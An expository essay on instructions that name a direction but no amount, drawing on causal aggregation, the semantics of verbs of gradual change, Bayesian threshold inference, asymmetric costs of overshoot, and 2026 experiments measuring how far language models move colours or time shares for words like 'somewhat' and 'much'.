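# Instructions That Name a Direction but No Amount: How Far to Push an Aggregate

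## What an instruction to raise or lower a quantity leaves unsaid

A directional instruction is a request to raise or lower a quantity, without a target level. "Raise GDP" is an example. It gives only a direction for gross domestic product, the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a period. "Lower your cholesterol" and "turn the heating up" have the same form. The principal gives the instruction, and the agent, which may be a person, institution or machine, carries it out.

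An instruction to raise or lower a quantity doesn't specify how far the quantity should move, how fast, by what means, or how much may be sacrificed elsewhere. People still follow such instructions every day without trouble, mostly because whoever gives the instruction and whoever carries it out expect roughly the same thing.

The most obvious omission is the amount, which official instructions often specify only in part. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030 include raising GDP. According to UN DESA's *Promote sustained, inclusive and sustainable economic growth*, the UN economic department's page on the eighth goal, the least developed countries should grow by at least 7 per cent a year. Every other country should sustain growth per head "in accordance with national circumstances", so a finance minister in Lisbon or Seoul must work out whether 1 per cent is enough.

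An instruction can set a deadline without setting an amount. Another target under the same goal was to "substantially reduce", by 2020, the share of young people who are neither working nor studying. That share was 21.8 per cent in 2015 and 21.7 per cent in 2023. A drop of a tenth of a point isn't substantial, but the wording doesn't settle whether two points would have been enough.

Raising one quantity often means lowering another, sometimes by plain arithmetic. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) considers a person whose day divides into work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which always add up to 24 hours. "Exercise more" is then also an instruction to do less of something else, and the health effect of the extra exercise can't be separated from the effect of the lost sleep or work. Some principals deal with such trade-offs by ranking their aims. According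 to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority must help the economy grow "in the medium to long term", as far as is reasonably possible while it works towards its primary objectives. This gives a rough pace and a ranking, but no amount. The trade-off is a more serious problem when the quantity is a proxy, something measurable that the principal pursues in place of what they care about. For example, a government that wants GDP to rise usually wants the jobs and incomes that tend to come with it.

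An instruction to raise or lower a quantity also leaves out the means, and this omission is the hardest to notice. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask which of the political instruments that influence gross national product, a close relative of GDP, should count as interventions on it, and they don't think the answer is obvious. A tax cut, a new dam and a longer working week might each add the same amount to national output, but a voter could welcome one and detest another.

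### Totals and the ways of changing them

GDP is an aggregate, a single quantity computed from many others, called its components. Nobody can change an aggregate directly. A minister raises GDP by changing what particular firms and households produce. The(particular) set of changes in the components is called the realization of the change in the aggregate, and one change in the aggregate usually has a great many possible realizations.

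Researchers who ask what effect an aggregate has also have to specify how it changes. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, mention the question of how a boost to GDP would affect civil conflict. No one can answer it without first deciding how the boost comes about. They therefore pair every intervention on an aggregate with a "micro-realization", a probability distribution over component values that all produce the requested total. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, go further and argue that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes such a distribution, though researchers generally leave it implicit.

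Like a researcher's claim, a principal's instruction plausibly rests on an assumption about how the quantity will change. Someone who says "raise GDP" expects good things to follow from a higher GDP, and that expectation depends on some idea, perhaps a vague one, of how GDP rises. The presupposed realization is the kind of realization the principal takes for granted when giving the instruction. It can be as loose as "the way economies normally grow", and the principal rarely mentions it and may never have thought about it.

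### The cholesterol example

The standard illustration of the problem is a hypothetical medical example in Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. They don't know that the total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which causes heart disease in the example, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with these diets give conflicting results.

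Suppose a patient has 150 units of LDL cholesterol and 50 of HDL, for a total of 200 if we ignore the smaller fractions. A diet that removes 20 units of either one lowers the total to 180. A doctor who had asked only for a lower total would have to call both results a success, even though, on the example's assumptions, losing LDL makes the patient safer and losing HDL puts the patient in more danger.

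Spirtes and Scheines put made-up probabilities on a version in which each component is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

With the assumed frequencies for each component, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48. Setting the total to "medium" can therefore lower the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8. This is an ambiguous manipulation, meaning one that sets an aggregate to a value whose different realizations have different effects. Naming the amount doesn't remove the ambiguity, since "medium" is already as exact as the scale allows.

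Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer someone who asks what a medium total does to the risk of heart disease. One can report the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8, put prior probabilities on the components and average over them, or simply reply "can't tell". They warn against giving a single figure without indicating that it is one of several, and point out that a randomized trial would do this. A trial of one diet might find 0.1, for example, and its data would not show that another way of reaching the same total leads to 0.8.

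The ambiguity also depends on which outcome is considered. In a second version of the example, a medium total gives a heart disease risk of 0.3 whichever component is high, so its effect on heart disease is definite. But HDL also causes a separate disease in the model, and the risk of that disease still depends on which component is high. A principal who cares about a single outcome may be able to ignore how the aggregate is realized, but one who cares about many outcomes, as anyone who wants a higher GDP presumably does, seldom can.

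The medical evidence is less clear-cut than the example, because whether HDL protects anyone is in dispute. The evidence on LDL is strong. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* reports a 2012 analysis of genetic data from 312,321 people, in which LDL cholesterol lower by 1 millimole per litre from birth was associated with 54.5 per cent less coronary heart disease. For HDL, *A Comprehensive Review of the Genetics of Dyslipidemias* reports that drugs that raise HDL cholesterol have so far shown no protective effect on the heart, but the genetic study *Biomedical consequences of elevated cholesterol-containing lipoproteins and apolipoproteins* found lower odds of coronary disease with higher HDL cholesterol (an odds ratio of 0.75 per standard deviation). The logical point holds either way, because even if HDL does nothing, cutting LDL by 20 units still helps and cutting HDL by 20 units does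 not.

### When a change in an average has one definite effect

For averages there is an exact condition. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, considers components X₁ to Xₙ, each with its own outcome, where raising component i by one unit raises its outcome by a fixed amount βᵢ and affects no other outcome. With equal weights, an agent who changes the components by s₁ to sₙ changes

- the average component by (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, and
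- the average outcome by (β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ)/n.

An instruction about the average component has a definite effect if every permitted way of reaching the same average leads to the same average outcome. Huang proves that this happens exactly when some single number b satisfies

β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ = b(s₁ + … + sₙ)

for every permitted set of changes. That number b is then the effect of moving the average by one unit.

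If the agent may change the components in any way, the condition holds only if all the effects are equal. This is because the agent could change component i alone, which reduces the equation to βᵢ = b, and the same is true for every component. If the agent may only shift every component by the same amount, the condition always holds, and b is the average of the βs.

Huang's own example has two components with effects 2 and 0. The instruction is to lower their average by 1.

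| Realization | Change in X₁ | Change in X₂ | Change in average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both equally | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lower only the second | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Lower only the first | −2 | 0 | −2 |

"The effect of lowering the average by 1" has no single value without a restriction on how the cut is divided between the components. If only equal shifts are allowed, the average outcome falls by 1. Other restrictions also give a single value. If three quarters of the total cut must come from the first component, the changes are −1.5 and −0.5, and the average outcome falls by 1.5. A tight enough restriction always removes the ambiguity, but it can still give the principal the wrong result, so the agent needs the restriction that the principal had in mind.

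This problem would not arise if the components had equal effects. For a weighted sum, that means each component's effect must be proportional to its weight in the total. Tsao and colleagues call this a rather strong assumption, and it does seem to be one. Their example is schooling, which economists often measure in years. If the condition held, an extra year of kindergarten would affect a person's later wages as much as an extra year of high school.

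A more promising idea is to use experience to fill in the mix of components that the instruction presupposes. Zhu and colleagues define a "natural" intervention as one that sets the aggregate to a value while keeping the mix of components that ordinarily accompanies that value. This is close to what a principal seems to mean by "the usual way", and it doesn't require the principal to know how the components work, but it does require that the requested value has occurred before.

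### How the amount can change the means

The means of changing a quantity often depend on the size of the change, because a method that works for a small change may reach its limit before it produces a large one. A principal therefore often can't choose the method once and then ask for as much change as they like.

The two-component example shows this if neither component can go below zero. Suppose the first starts at 10 and the second at 3. An agent who lowers both equally can bring the average down by 3, and each unit of that reduction lowers the average outcome by 1, as before. The second component is then at zero, so any further cut has to come from the first alone, and each further unit off the average lowers the average outcome by 2. The instruction is the same and the agent is still willing to use the usual method, but that method can't lower the average by more than 3. In the simpler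 cholesterol case, the patient has 50 units of HDL, so no diet could take 60 units off the total through HDL alone.

Economists face the same limit when they use estimates from small shocks to predict the effects of large ones. *Causal State-Dependent Local Projections* (2026), a paper on estimating how economy-wide shocks affect individual households and firms, warns that a straight-line approximation may become unreliable once a shock moves the economy into a different region. Its examples include many people hitting their borrowing limits at once, and interest rates reaching the zero lower bound, below which a central bank can hardly cut them. Past such points, more of the same cause may no longer bring more of the same effect.

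Tsao and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the standard model. To report the effect of an aggregate as one number, a researcher has to assume that each additional unit has the same effect at every level. They describe this as a particularly strong assumption that generally fails when effects are not linear. They also point out that ordinary data may not contain a mix of components to copy for values well outside past experience, though predicting what happens at such values is often why people study causes. The presupposed realization is therefore most useful for changes of a familiar size, since for a very large change it may not specify a mix, or may specify an impossible one.

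### Three ways to read the instruction

An agent who must act on a direction alone has to choose an amount. The instruction has three natural readings, which call for different amounts. On the "any improvement" reading, GDP growth of a hundredth of a per cent is enough. On the "normal improvement" reading, the agent aims for a change within the normal range, meaning the sizes usual for that quantity in that setting. On the "as much as possible" reading, there is no amount at which the agent should stop.

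The UN's statisticians have had to choose among these, since many of their indicators have a desirable direction but no target value. Where an increase is desirable, the Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) uses the average annual growth rate since the baseline year, usually 2015. A rate of 2 per cent or more counts as on track. A rate from zero up to 0.5 per cent counts as stagnation, so "any improvement" is not enough. The rule is closer to "normal improvement", but only loosely, because the same 2 per cent applies to every such indicator, however fast or slowly it usually moves.

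Some of the UN's regional commissions set more ambitious targets by averaging the rates of change of a region's best performers and applying that average to everyone. This leans towards "as much as possible", but the target is a rate that some countries have actually achieved. The UN Statistics Division decided against using the method globally, partly because countries differ so much that the best performers' rate might be unrealistic for the rest.

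Decision theorists distinguish between maximizing, which is choosing the option that scores highest on the quantity, and satisficing, which is choosing an option that reaches a level that counts as good enough, called the aspiration level. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s. The reading "as much as possible" calls for maximizing. The other two readings call for satisficing, with the aspiration level just above the present value in one case and somewhere in the normal range in the other.

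A wrong reading can lead the agent to do too little or to overshoot, moving the quantity further in the requested direction than the principal wanted. "Normal improvement" seems the safest guess. A change of that size is also likely to be achievable in the way the principal assumed, because changes of a usual size have usually come about in usual ways. But the agent may still achieve it in some other way. A doctor who aims to cut total cholesterol by an ordinary 20 units, and stops there, can still take all 20 from the HDL.

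## Lengthening trousers: how listeners supply an unstated amount

"The tailor lengthened my trousers in an hour" doesn't say how many centimetres the tailor added. A listener still assumes the tailor added a particular amount, roughly what the trousers needed, and then stopped. "The dripping water lengthened the icicle for an hour" has the same verb but suggests no such amount. *Telicity Corresponds to Degree of Change*, a set of lecture notes on semantics, gives both examples and attributes the difference to what people know about trousers and icicles.

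Linguists have mostly studied reports of change like these, but their results also apply to instructions. An agent has complied with "lengthen the trousers" only if "the agent lengthened the trousers" is true afterwards. So whatever determines how much lengthening makes the report true also determines the minimum the agent must do.

### The amount inside the verb

Hay, Kennedy and Levin proposed in 1999 that verbs of gradual change, such as "lengthen", "cool" and "straighten", contain an unspoken amount, d. To lengthen something is to bring about an event in which

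length at the end = length at the beginning + d.

A phrase such as "by five centimetres" gives d a value. Without such a phrase, the listener has to get the value from elsewhere or settle for "some amount".

Kennedy and Levin developed this idea in *Measure of Change* (2008). They argued that such a verb expresses a measure-of-change function, which takes an object and an event and returns how much the object changed during the event. The zero point is the object's state when the event began. Kennedy points out in *The composition of incremental change* that "the canyon widened 30 kilometres" therefore means that it became 30 kilometres wider, not 30 kilometres wide.

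A verb like "lengthen" applies only if the change meets a standard. Every measure of change has a zero point, so the standard can always be the minimum, which any change meets. Some measures also have a maximum. A perfectly straight rope, for example, can't become any straighter. Linguists call a scale with such an end point closed. Length and width are open scales because they have no maximum. The difference shows in the word "completely", which works with "straight" but sounds wrong with "long".

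Time phrases show which standard a listener has used. "In ten minutes" goes with an event that has its own end point, while "for ten minutes" goes with one that could have continued.

| Sentence | Time phrase that fits | Source of the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| They straightened the rope | in ten minutes | the scale, which ends at "perfectly straight" |
| They widened the road by five metres | in ten weeks | the stated amount |
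| Kim raised the blinds | in five seconds | knowledge of how blinds work |
| Kim raised the volume | for fifteen seconds | none |

A second test is to interrupt the work. Workers who stop halfway through widening a road have already widened it, but people who stop halfway through straightening a rope may not have straightened it.

Listeners normally take "straighten" to mean "make completely straight", although it could also mean "make a bit straighter". Kennedy explains this by a tendency to prefer the stronger of two readings when one implies the other, and a rope that has become fully straight has also become straighter. The maximum is only a default, since a speaker can say "I straightened the rope, but not completely" without contradiction.

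A directional instruction can mean any improvement, a normal improvement, or as much improvement as possible. "Straighten the rope" means as much as possible, which is safe because the work ends once the rope is straight. GDP has no greatest value, so on this account "raise GDP" requires only some rise. If the principal wants more than a token rise, the agent has to learn that from the context.

### What counts as enough

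Kearns (2005), in *Telic Senses of Deadjectival Verbs*, objects that the top of the scale is the wrong stopping point even for verbs whose scale has one. Darkness has a maximum, the complete absence of light. Yet a speaker can say "the sky darkened in an hour, but it wasn't completely dark", but not "the sky darkened in an hour, but it wasn't dark". Kearns concludes that the change runs until the plain adjective applies, so the sky darkens until it is dark. The verbs "dry" and "empty" seem to require reaching a maximum only because the matching adjectives, taken strictly, describe one.

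The point at which a plain adjective starts to apply can depend on what people want the thing for. If the soup cooled in ten minutes "so we had to reheat it", "cool" means too cool to eat. If it cooled in ten minutes "so we started eating it", "cool" means cool enough to eat. The listener can tell which temperature is meant from what the people were trying to do.

Some verbs describe changes with no such state to reach. According to Kearns, "the gap widened in a few minutes" is acceptable only if it means that a few minutes passed before the gap was wider, and the gap may still be narrow. "The price increased in a month" works the same way. "Raise", as in "raise GDP", seems to belong with these verbs, since English has no adjective for a GDP that someone has raised enough.

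Kearns also explains the trousers differently. Hay, Kennedy and Levin had suggested that trousers have a conventional maximum length, which closes an otherwise open scale. But then a finished pair should count as "completely long", and nobody would call it that. Kearns argues that the stopping point comes from the tailor's routine, which is to unpick the old stitching, pin the cloth at its new length and sew it up again. Halfway through this job, the trousers aren't halfway to their new length. Many everyday instructions probably get their stopping point this way, but raising GDP has no final step to supply one.

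Kennedy and Levin explained the soup example by proposing that a particular temperature, such as room temperature, has become a conventional part of the meaning of "cool". McNally (2017), in *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements*, finds this less plausible as the examples accumulate. A person can finish sharpening a pencil although nothing is maximally sharp. Gelatin that has finished hardening is still fairly soft, and fruit that has finished drying is still leathery. McNally also quotes a winemaking guide's instruction to keep adding sugar until the wine is to the reader's taste. The verbs "sharpen", "harden", "dry" and "sweeten" are unlikely to each carry a stored value for every such use. McNally proposes instead that people can use these verbs with an end point whenever they can identify the relevant standard in the situation. Closed scales usually make the standard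 easier to identify, which would explain why Kennedy and Levin's rule works as often as it does.

The objection looks sound. The winemaking guide gives no quantity of sugar, but it gives a test the winemaker can apply after each spoonful. A principal who can't name an amount may still be able to supply a test like that, so an agent should look for one.

### How the normal range sets a threshold

If context supplies the standard, a listener needs some way of getting from the context to an amount. Lassiter and Goodman have proposed one for adjectives such as "long" and "tall". Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, illustrate it with a garden pole. Someone says "that pole is long". The listener knows neither the pole's length, ℓ, nor the threshold, θ, above which a pole counts as long, and works out both at once using Bayes' rule:

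P(ℓ, θ | "long") ∝ P("long" | ℓ, θ) × P(ℓ) × P(θ)

Here P(ℓ) is what the listener already believes about the lengths of garden poles. P(θ) is flat, meaning the listener starts with no opinion about the threshold. The remaining factor is the chance that a sensible speaker would call a pole of length ℓ "long" instead of saying nothing. That chance rises with how much the listener would learn from the word and falls with the effort of saying it.

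Suppose a share p of all poles is longer than θ. Hearing "long" rules out the other poles, so it multiplies the probability of the pole's true length by 1/p. If three quarters of poles pass the threshold, the word makes the true length only a third more probable, and a speaker would hardly bother to say it. If one pole in a hundred passes, the word is very informative, but this pole is unlikely to be one that it fits. When the only choice is between saying "long" and staying silent, the model gives each threshold a weight of

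p × k / (k + p^λ).

The number λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the more useful option, and k = e^(−λc), where c is the effort of saying the word, so k gets smaller as that effort increases. With the invented values λ = 4 and c = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Share of poles longer than the threshold | Weight of that threshold |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.01 |

The listener concludes that the pole is clearly longer than most, but probably not extremely long. The listener infers the threshold from the normal range of pole lengths, without being told a number. If every pole in the shop were twice as long, the threshold would double too.

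The calculation needs a comparison class, the group of things whose normal range the listener uses as a reference. "Tall" requires more height if the speaker means tall for a basketball player rather than for a person. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an extension in which a listener who isn't sure which class applies gives each a probability and infers the class along with the height. Agents face the same uncertainty about instructions, since a 3 per cent rise in prices may be large for one shop and small for a country with high inflation.

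Qing and Franke (2014) offer a rival account in which a community settles on thresholds that help its members guess the right degree on average. Speakers learn these thresholds as conventions, so listeners don't work them out afresh each time. The conventions still depend on how the things in the comparison class vary, and both accounts therefore rely heavily on knowledge of the normal range.

### Experiments on human listeners

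Xiang and colleagues tested both models on people. They first measured what people regard as normal. Ninety-seven English speakers in the United States looked at 48 sets of five pictures, half showing everyday objects such as candles and nails and half showing geometric shapes. The pictures in a set differed in one respect, such as height or straightness, and each participant chose the "most likely" one. The researchers used no adjectives at this stage so that answers would reflect beliefs about objects rather than habits of speech. The choices were spread out for properties like size and height but tended to cluster at one end of the scale for properties like straightness.

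In two further tasks, participants judged whether an adjective was true of an object and estimated the degree a speaker had in mind. The researchers fed the measured beliefs into the two Bayesian models and compared the predictions with these answers. The models predicted the estimates of degree better than the judgements of truth. Their predictions were best overall when the researchers added the fixed thresholds of semantic theory, such as a maximum for "straight". An agent with a directional instruction also has to estimate what the speaker has in mind, the task whose answers the models predicted better.

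The support is weaker than it first looks because it depends on how the researchers measured the normal range. When they asked participants to rate all five pictures with sliders, the resulting beliefs were almost evenly spread across the pictures and hardly differed between kinds of adjective. Xiang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The participants were also interpreting descriptions of pictures, and people may interpret a request for a change differently.

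Evidence from children supports the distinction between open and closed scales. In two studies, Syrett found that children shift the standard for "big" and "long" to suit the objects in front of them, but don't do so for "full" or "spotted". *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) had both people and a language model estimate, from 0 to 100, how strong an athlete must be to count as "strong".

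### Silence about the amount as evidence

The same reasoning applies to what a speaker leaves out. Suppose a café owner who is going away for a month tells the manager to "raise our prices". The manager thinks the owner wants a rise of 1, 3 or 10 per cent, and knows roughly how often an owner who wanted each of these would give the instruction without a figure.

| Rise the owner wants | Probability beforehand | Chance of saying only "raise our prices" | Product | Probability afterwards |
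|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.51, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Before the owner spoke, the manager expected the owner to want a rise of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.7 per cent. Afterwards, the expected rise is about 2.0 per cent. Although the owner said nothing against a 10 per cent rise, the probability that the owner wants one has fallen from one in ten to one in fifty.

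The fall comes entirely from the third column. An owner who wants an ordinary rise can leave the figure out, because the manager will probably guess something close to it. An owner who wants 10 per cent can predict that the manager will guess too low, so they have a strong reason to mention the figure. Owners who say no figure are therefore more likely to want an ordinary rise, and the manager can take the missing figure as evidence of that. Inverse reward design, a method from AI research, makes a similar inference when it treats the reward a designer wrote for an AI system as evidence of what the designer wanted.

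The inference fails if owners with extreme wishes are as likely as anyone else to stay silent. An owner who is new to the trade, for example, might believe that cafés raise their prices by 10 per cent all the time and so see no need to give a figure. If the chance of silence in the bottom row is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the probability of the 10 per cent wish stays at about 0.11 and the expected rise at about 2.7 per cent, so the manager learns almost nothing from the silence. The inference can also go wrong if the owner and the manager assume different normal ranges, for example because the owner has just seen a supplier's new price list.

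It also fails if the owner has no amount in mind. Suppose half of all owners are like this and always say just "raise our prices", while the other half behave as in the table. Hearing no figure then raises the probability that this owner has no amount in mind from 0.5 to about 0.66. For such an owner, 2 per cent is an estimate of something that doesn't exist. The manager would do better to consider which results the owner would be happy with on returning, much as the people with the soup knew whether they were waiting to eat it.

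### When overshoot costs more than undershoot

Even a good estimate of what the owner wants isn't enough to decide how much to raise prices, because raising them too much can do more harm than raising them too little. If prices go up too little, the manager can raise them again next month, and the café loses a little income in the meantime. If they go up too much, some regular customers may leave and not return when prices come back down.

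Suppose that each percentage point above the owner's wish costs 1 unit and each point below it costs only 0.2, because the manager can make up the difference later. With the probabilities from the last column of the table, the expected costs are:

| Rise the manager chooses | Expected points too high | Expected points too low | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
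| 3% | 1.18 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 8.04 | 0 | 8.04 |

The manager's best estimate of the intended rise was 2 per cent, but a rise of that size costs, on average, more than three times as much as a rise of 1 per cent. The smallest rise is the best choice here, even though the manager expects it to be too small.

The result depends on which error is harder to undo. If the losses assigned to the two errors are swapped, 3 per cent becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of about 0.37. An engineer told to "lower the pressure" in a boiler that is close to bursting shouldn't begin with a token reduction. Starting small also helps only if the step is large enough to have a visible effect and someone checks the result and can order more. A manager who adds 1 per cent and then forgets about it leaves the increase too small.

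Asking avoids both errors if the owner knows the answer. In the example, it is worthwhile if the trouble of asking amounts to less than 0.19 units, the expected loss from the best guess, so the manager should probably phone unless the owner is very hard to reach. An owner who has no figure in mind may make one up if asked "How much?", so "What is the rise for?" may get a more useful answer. If the owner says that milk has become more expensive, the manager can work out how much extra the café spends on milk and raise prices just enough to cover it.

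## Darker colours and larger shares: the amounts language models choose

Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer requests, often receive instructions that name a direction but no amount, such as "make it darker" or "spend more time on this". They usually act straight away, without asking how far to go. Two experiments from 2026 measured how far they go. In one, models corrected colours, and the researchers compared each correction with the one the colour needed. In the other, a model changed how a group of architects divide their working time, and the researcher varied one word in the request.

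### A game of correcting colours

*ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player game. The guesser reads a colour's name, such as "faded old rose", and proposes a colour. The teacher sees the guess and a target hidden from the guesser, which is the colour that a contributor to a naming website had recorded under that name. The teacher sends a correction such as "make it darker and more green", and the guesser tries again. In the main version, the teacher was a simple program that worked out its directions from the target and never mentioned an amount. The guesser was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download.

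The researchers measured colours on three scales. Lightness runs from 0 to 100, and the green-to-red and blue-to-yellow scales each run from −128 to 127. The straight-line distance between two colours on these scales roughly matches how different they look. A guess within 5 units of the target counted as a success.

Across 1,000 colour names, three corrections cut the average distance from 42.3 units to 22.2, but the number of successes rose only from 5 to 38. Some improvement was to be expected, because each correction reveals something about the target. The game's results alone don't show why so much distance remained. The model may have gone the wrong way, spoiled one property while fixing another, or moved by the wrong amount.

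Loyola and colleagues dropped the names and gave Qwen3-14B a starting colour and one instruction about one scale, such as "make it somewhat more red". They used 12 starting colours, six directions and four wordings: "a little", "somewhat", "much" and no degree word. When the prompt explained which way each scale ran, the model did very well by the usual tests of following an instruction. All 288 answers moved the colour in the requested direction, and a stronger degree word produced a larger step in 210 of 216 comparisons, with ties in the other six. Without the explanation, only 228 answers went the right way.

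The sizes of the steps were much less orderly. These are the median steps from a pilot that also used 12 colours:

| Direction | "A little" | "Somewhat" | "Much" | "Much" as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 2.9 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 29% |
| Darker | 4.0 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 30% |
| More red | 1.1 | 5.1 | 75.8 | 30% |
| More green | 1.3 | 6.6 | 30.0 | 12% |
| More yellow | 4.5 | 7.4 | 54.3 | 21% |
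| More blue | 4.9 | 10.1 | 48.1 | 19% |

In a larger round with 32 colours, the steps towards red were about 1.1 units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". "Somewhat" moved a colour about six times as far as "a little", and "much" moved it eleven times as far as "somewhat". In the same tests, Google's Gemma 4 12B, another small model, had a median step of about 5.0 units for "a little more red", nearly five times Qwen3-14B's, but its step for "much more red" was shorter, at about 63. Someone who had learned how far "a little" moves a colour with one model would have to learn it again with the other.

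The last column of the table suggests one possible reason for the jump at "much". For three of the six directions, the step was about 30 per cent of the scale. The prompt stated where each scale ends, so the model may have treated "much" as a fraction of the whole scale rather than as a large correction by ordinary standards. The other three directions fit less well, possibly because many of the colours the model chose for "much" were too vivid for a screen to show and the software replaced them with colours a screen could show. This explanation is only a guess, but a test that stated different end points for the same scales could check it.

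### When a step in the right direction makes things worse

Let v be the change a colour still needs and u the change the model makes. Both are arrows in the three-dimensional space of colours, with lengths |v| and |u|. The distance to the target is |v| before the step and |v − u| after it, and Loyola and colleagues use the identity

|v − u|² − |v|² = |u|² − 2 v·u.

The product v·u equals |v| |u| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The step therefore reduces the error only if

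|u| < 2 |v| cos θ.

When the step points straight at the target, θ is zero and cos θ is 1, so any step shorter than twice the needed change reduces the error. A longer step overshoots and leaves the colour further from the target than it started. The less accurate the direction, the shorter a step must be to help. If the direction is 60 degrees off, cos θ is one half, and even a step of exactly the right length leaves the error the same size.

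Suppose a colour needs to become 24 units redder. A step aimed straight at the target reduces the error if it is shorter than 48 units. "Much more red" typically moves Qwen3-14B's colour by 76.3 units, which leaves it 52.3 units too red, over twice the original error. By the identity, the squared error rises by 76.3² − 2 × 24 × 76.3, or about 2,159, from 576 to about 2,735, which is 52.3². "Somewhat more red" moves the colour only 6.8 units, but this still reduces the error to 17.2 units.

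The same arithmetic for other needed changes, assuming perfect aim and the median step for each phrase, gives these remaining errors:

| Needed change towards red | After "a little" | After "somewhat" | After "much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 70.3 |
| 12 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 64.3 |
| 24 | 22.9 | 17.2 | 52.3 |
| 60 | 58.9 | 53.2 | 16.3 |

Asking this model for "much more red" brings the colour closer to the target only if it is more than about 38 units short. A speaker who considers 24 units a big correction, and so says "much", will move the colour further from the target.

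### Choosing the word by its measured effect

Loyola and colleagues tried a remedy that changes the teacher's wording and leaves the model unchanged. They recorded each model's median step for every phrase and direction on the 32 colours. A teacher who knows how much change is still needed then picks the phrase whose recorded step is closest to that amount. For a change of 24 units in red, the teacher picks "somewhat".

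They tested this on 128 new starting colours, with targets 6, 12 or 24 units away, about 2,100 targets in all. For comparison, a second teacher used a fixed rule that ignored the measurements: "a little" for needed changes below 9 units, "somewhat" from 9 up to 18, and "much" from there on. A third gave only the direction, and a fourth gave the exact number. Each model took one step. The average distances left over were:

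| What the teacher gave | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Degree word chosen by the fixed rule | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Degree word chosen by measured effect | 6.86 | 5.89 |
| Exact number | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Choosing words by their measured effect roughly halved the error compared with the fixed rule. Nearly all of the gain came from the 24-unit targets, where the new teacher often used "somewhat" instead of "much". The number of steps that left the colour further from its target fell from 318 to 58 for Qwen3-14B and from 333 to 75 for Gemma. In most cases the two teachers used the same words and got the same colour, so the median improvement was zero.

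The top two rows are more surprising, because adding a degree word by the fixed rule gave the models more information than the direction alone but didn't lower the average error. For Qwen3-14B the difference was too small to tell from chance, and for Gemma the average error was 2.7 units lower with the bare direction. Gemma did get within 5 units of the target more often with the fixed rule, 1,400 times against 924 with the bare direction, but a smaller number of very large overshoots cancelled that benefit in the average.

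Giving Qwen3-14B only a direction also worked poorly. The colours needed changes of 6, 12 or 24 units, in roughly equal numbers, so they started about 14 units from their targets on average. The instruction reduced that distance by only about two units.

The exact-number row shows that both models could apply an amount when given one. (Gemma garbled 27 of its numeric answers, all on instructions to add green, and the average excludes these.) The difficulty is choosing the amount. Measuring a model's responses helps only a principal who knows how much change is needed but can't, or would rather not, put a number on it. It helps a designer who can see that a red is slightly off, but not someone who says "raise GDP" with no amount in mind.

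Repeated correction helped a good deal. In a smaller test, Qwen3-14B had up to five tries at each of 200 targets, and the teacher stopped once the colour was close enough. With directions alone, 148 colours ended within 5 units of the target, compared with 192 with words chosen by measured effect. Directions alone took 516 steps, 152 of which increased the error, while the chosen words took 338 steps, 11 of which did.

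In another part of the study, the model moved a nearly correct colour much further from its target. The colour, "dull toy red", began only 2.4 units away. The teacher, which never mentioned amounts, still sent a direction. After one step the colour was 30 units away, and in two other runs, where the model had to write its answer in a different format, it was 36 and 49 units away. One colour isn't enough to show how common this is. But a person who says "a bit more muted" about a nearly finished design probably means a step of about 2 units, not 30.

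### Ten adverbs and five answers

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, control over an invented workplace where architects divide their time among three tasks. The shares must add up to 100 per cent. In response to the request "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", the model set the shares with a software tool. Tabach used ten words, ranked roughly from weak to strong: slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately, considerably, substantially, significantly, drastically and dramatically.

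The ten words produced only five different median shares. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each gave 50 per cent in all 30 runs. "Moderately" gave 45 per cent, less than "slightly". Tabach suspects the model treated "moderately" as an instruction to be moderate, which seems plausible. The five strongest words gave 60, 65 or 70 per cent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70. The rank correlation between Tabach's ordering and the model's answers was 0.845, where 1 is perfect agreement.

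Tabach never tried the request with no adverb, so the experiment can't show that weak words make this model choose 50 per cent. Any request for more innovation might have produced the same figure. For directional instructions, this is the most regrettable gap in the study, because "spend more time on innovation" is one of them.

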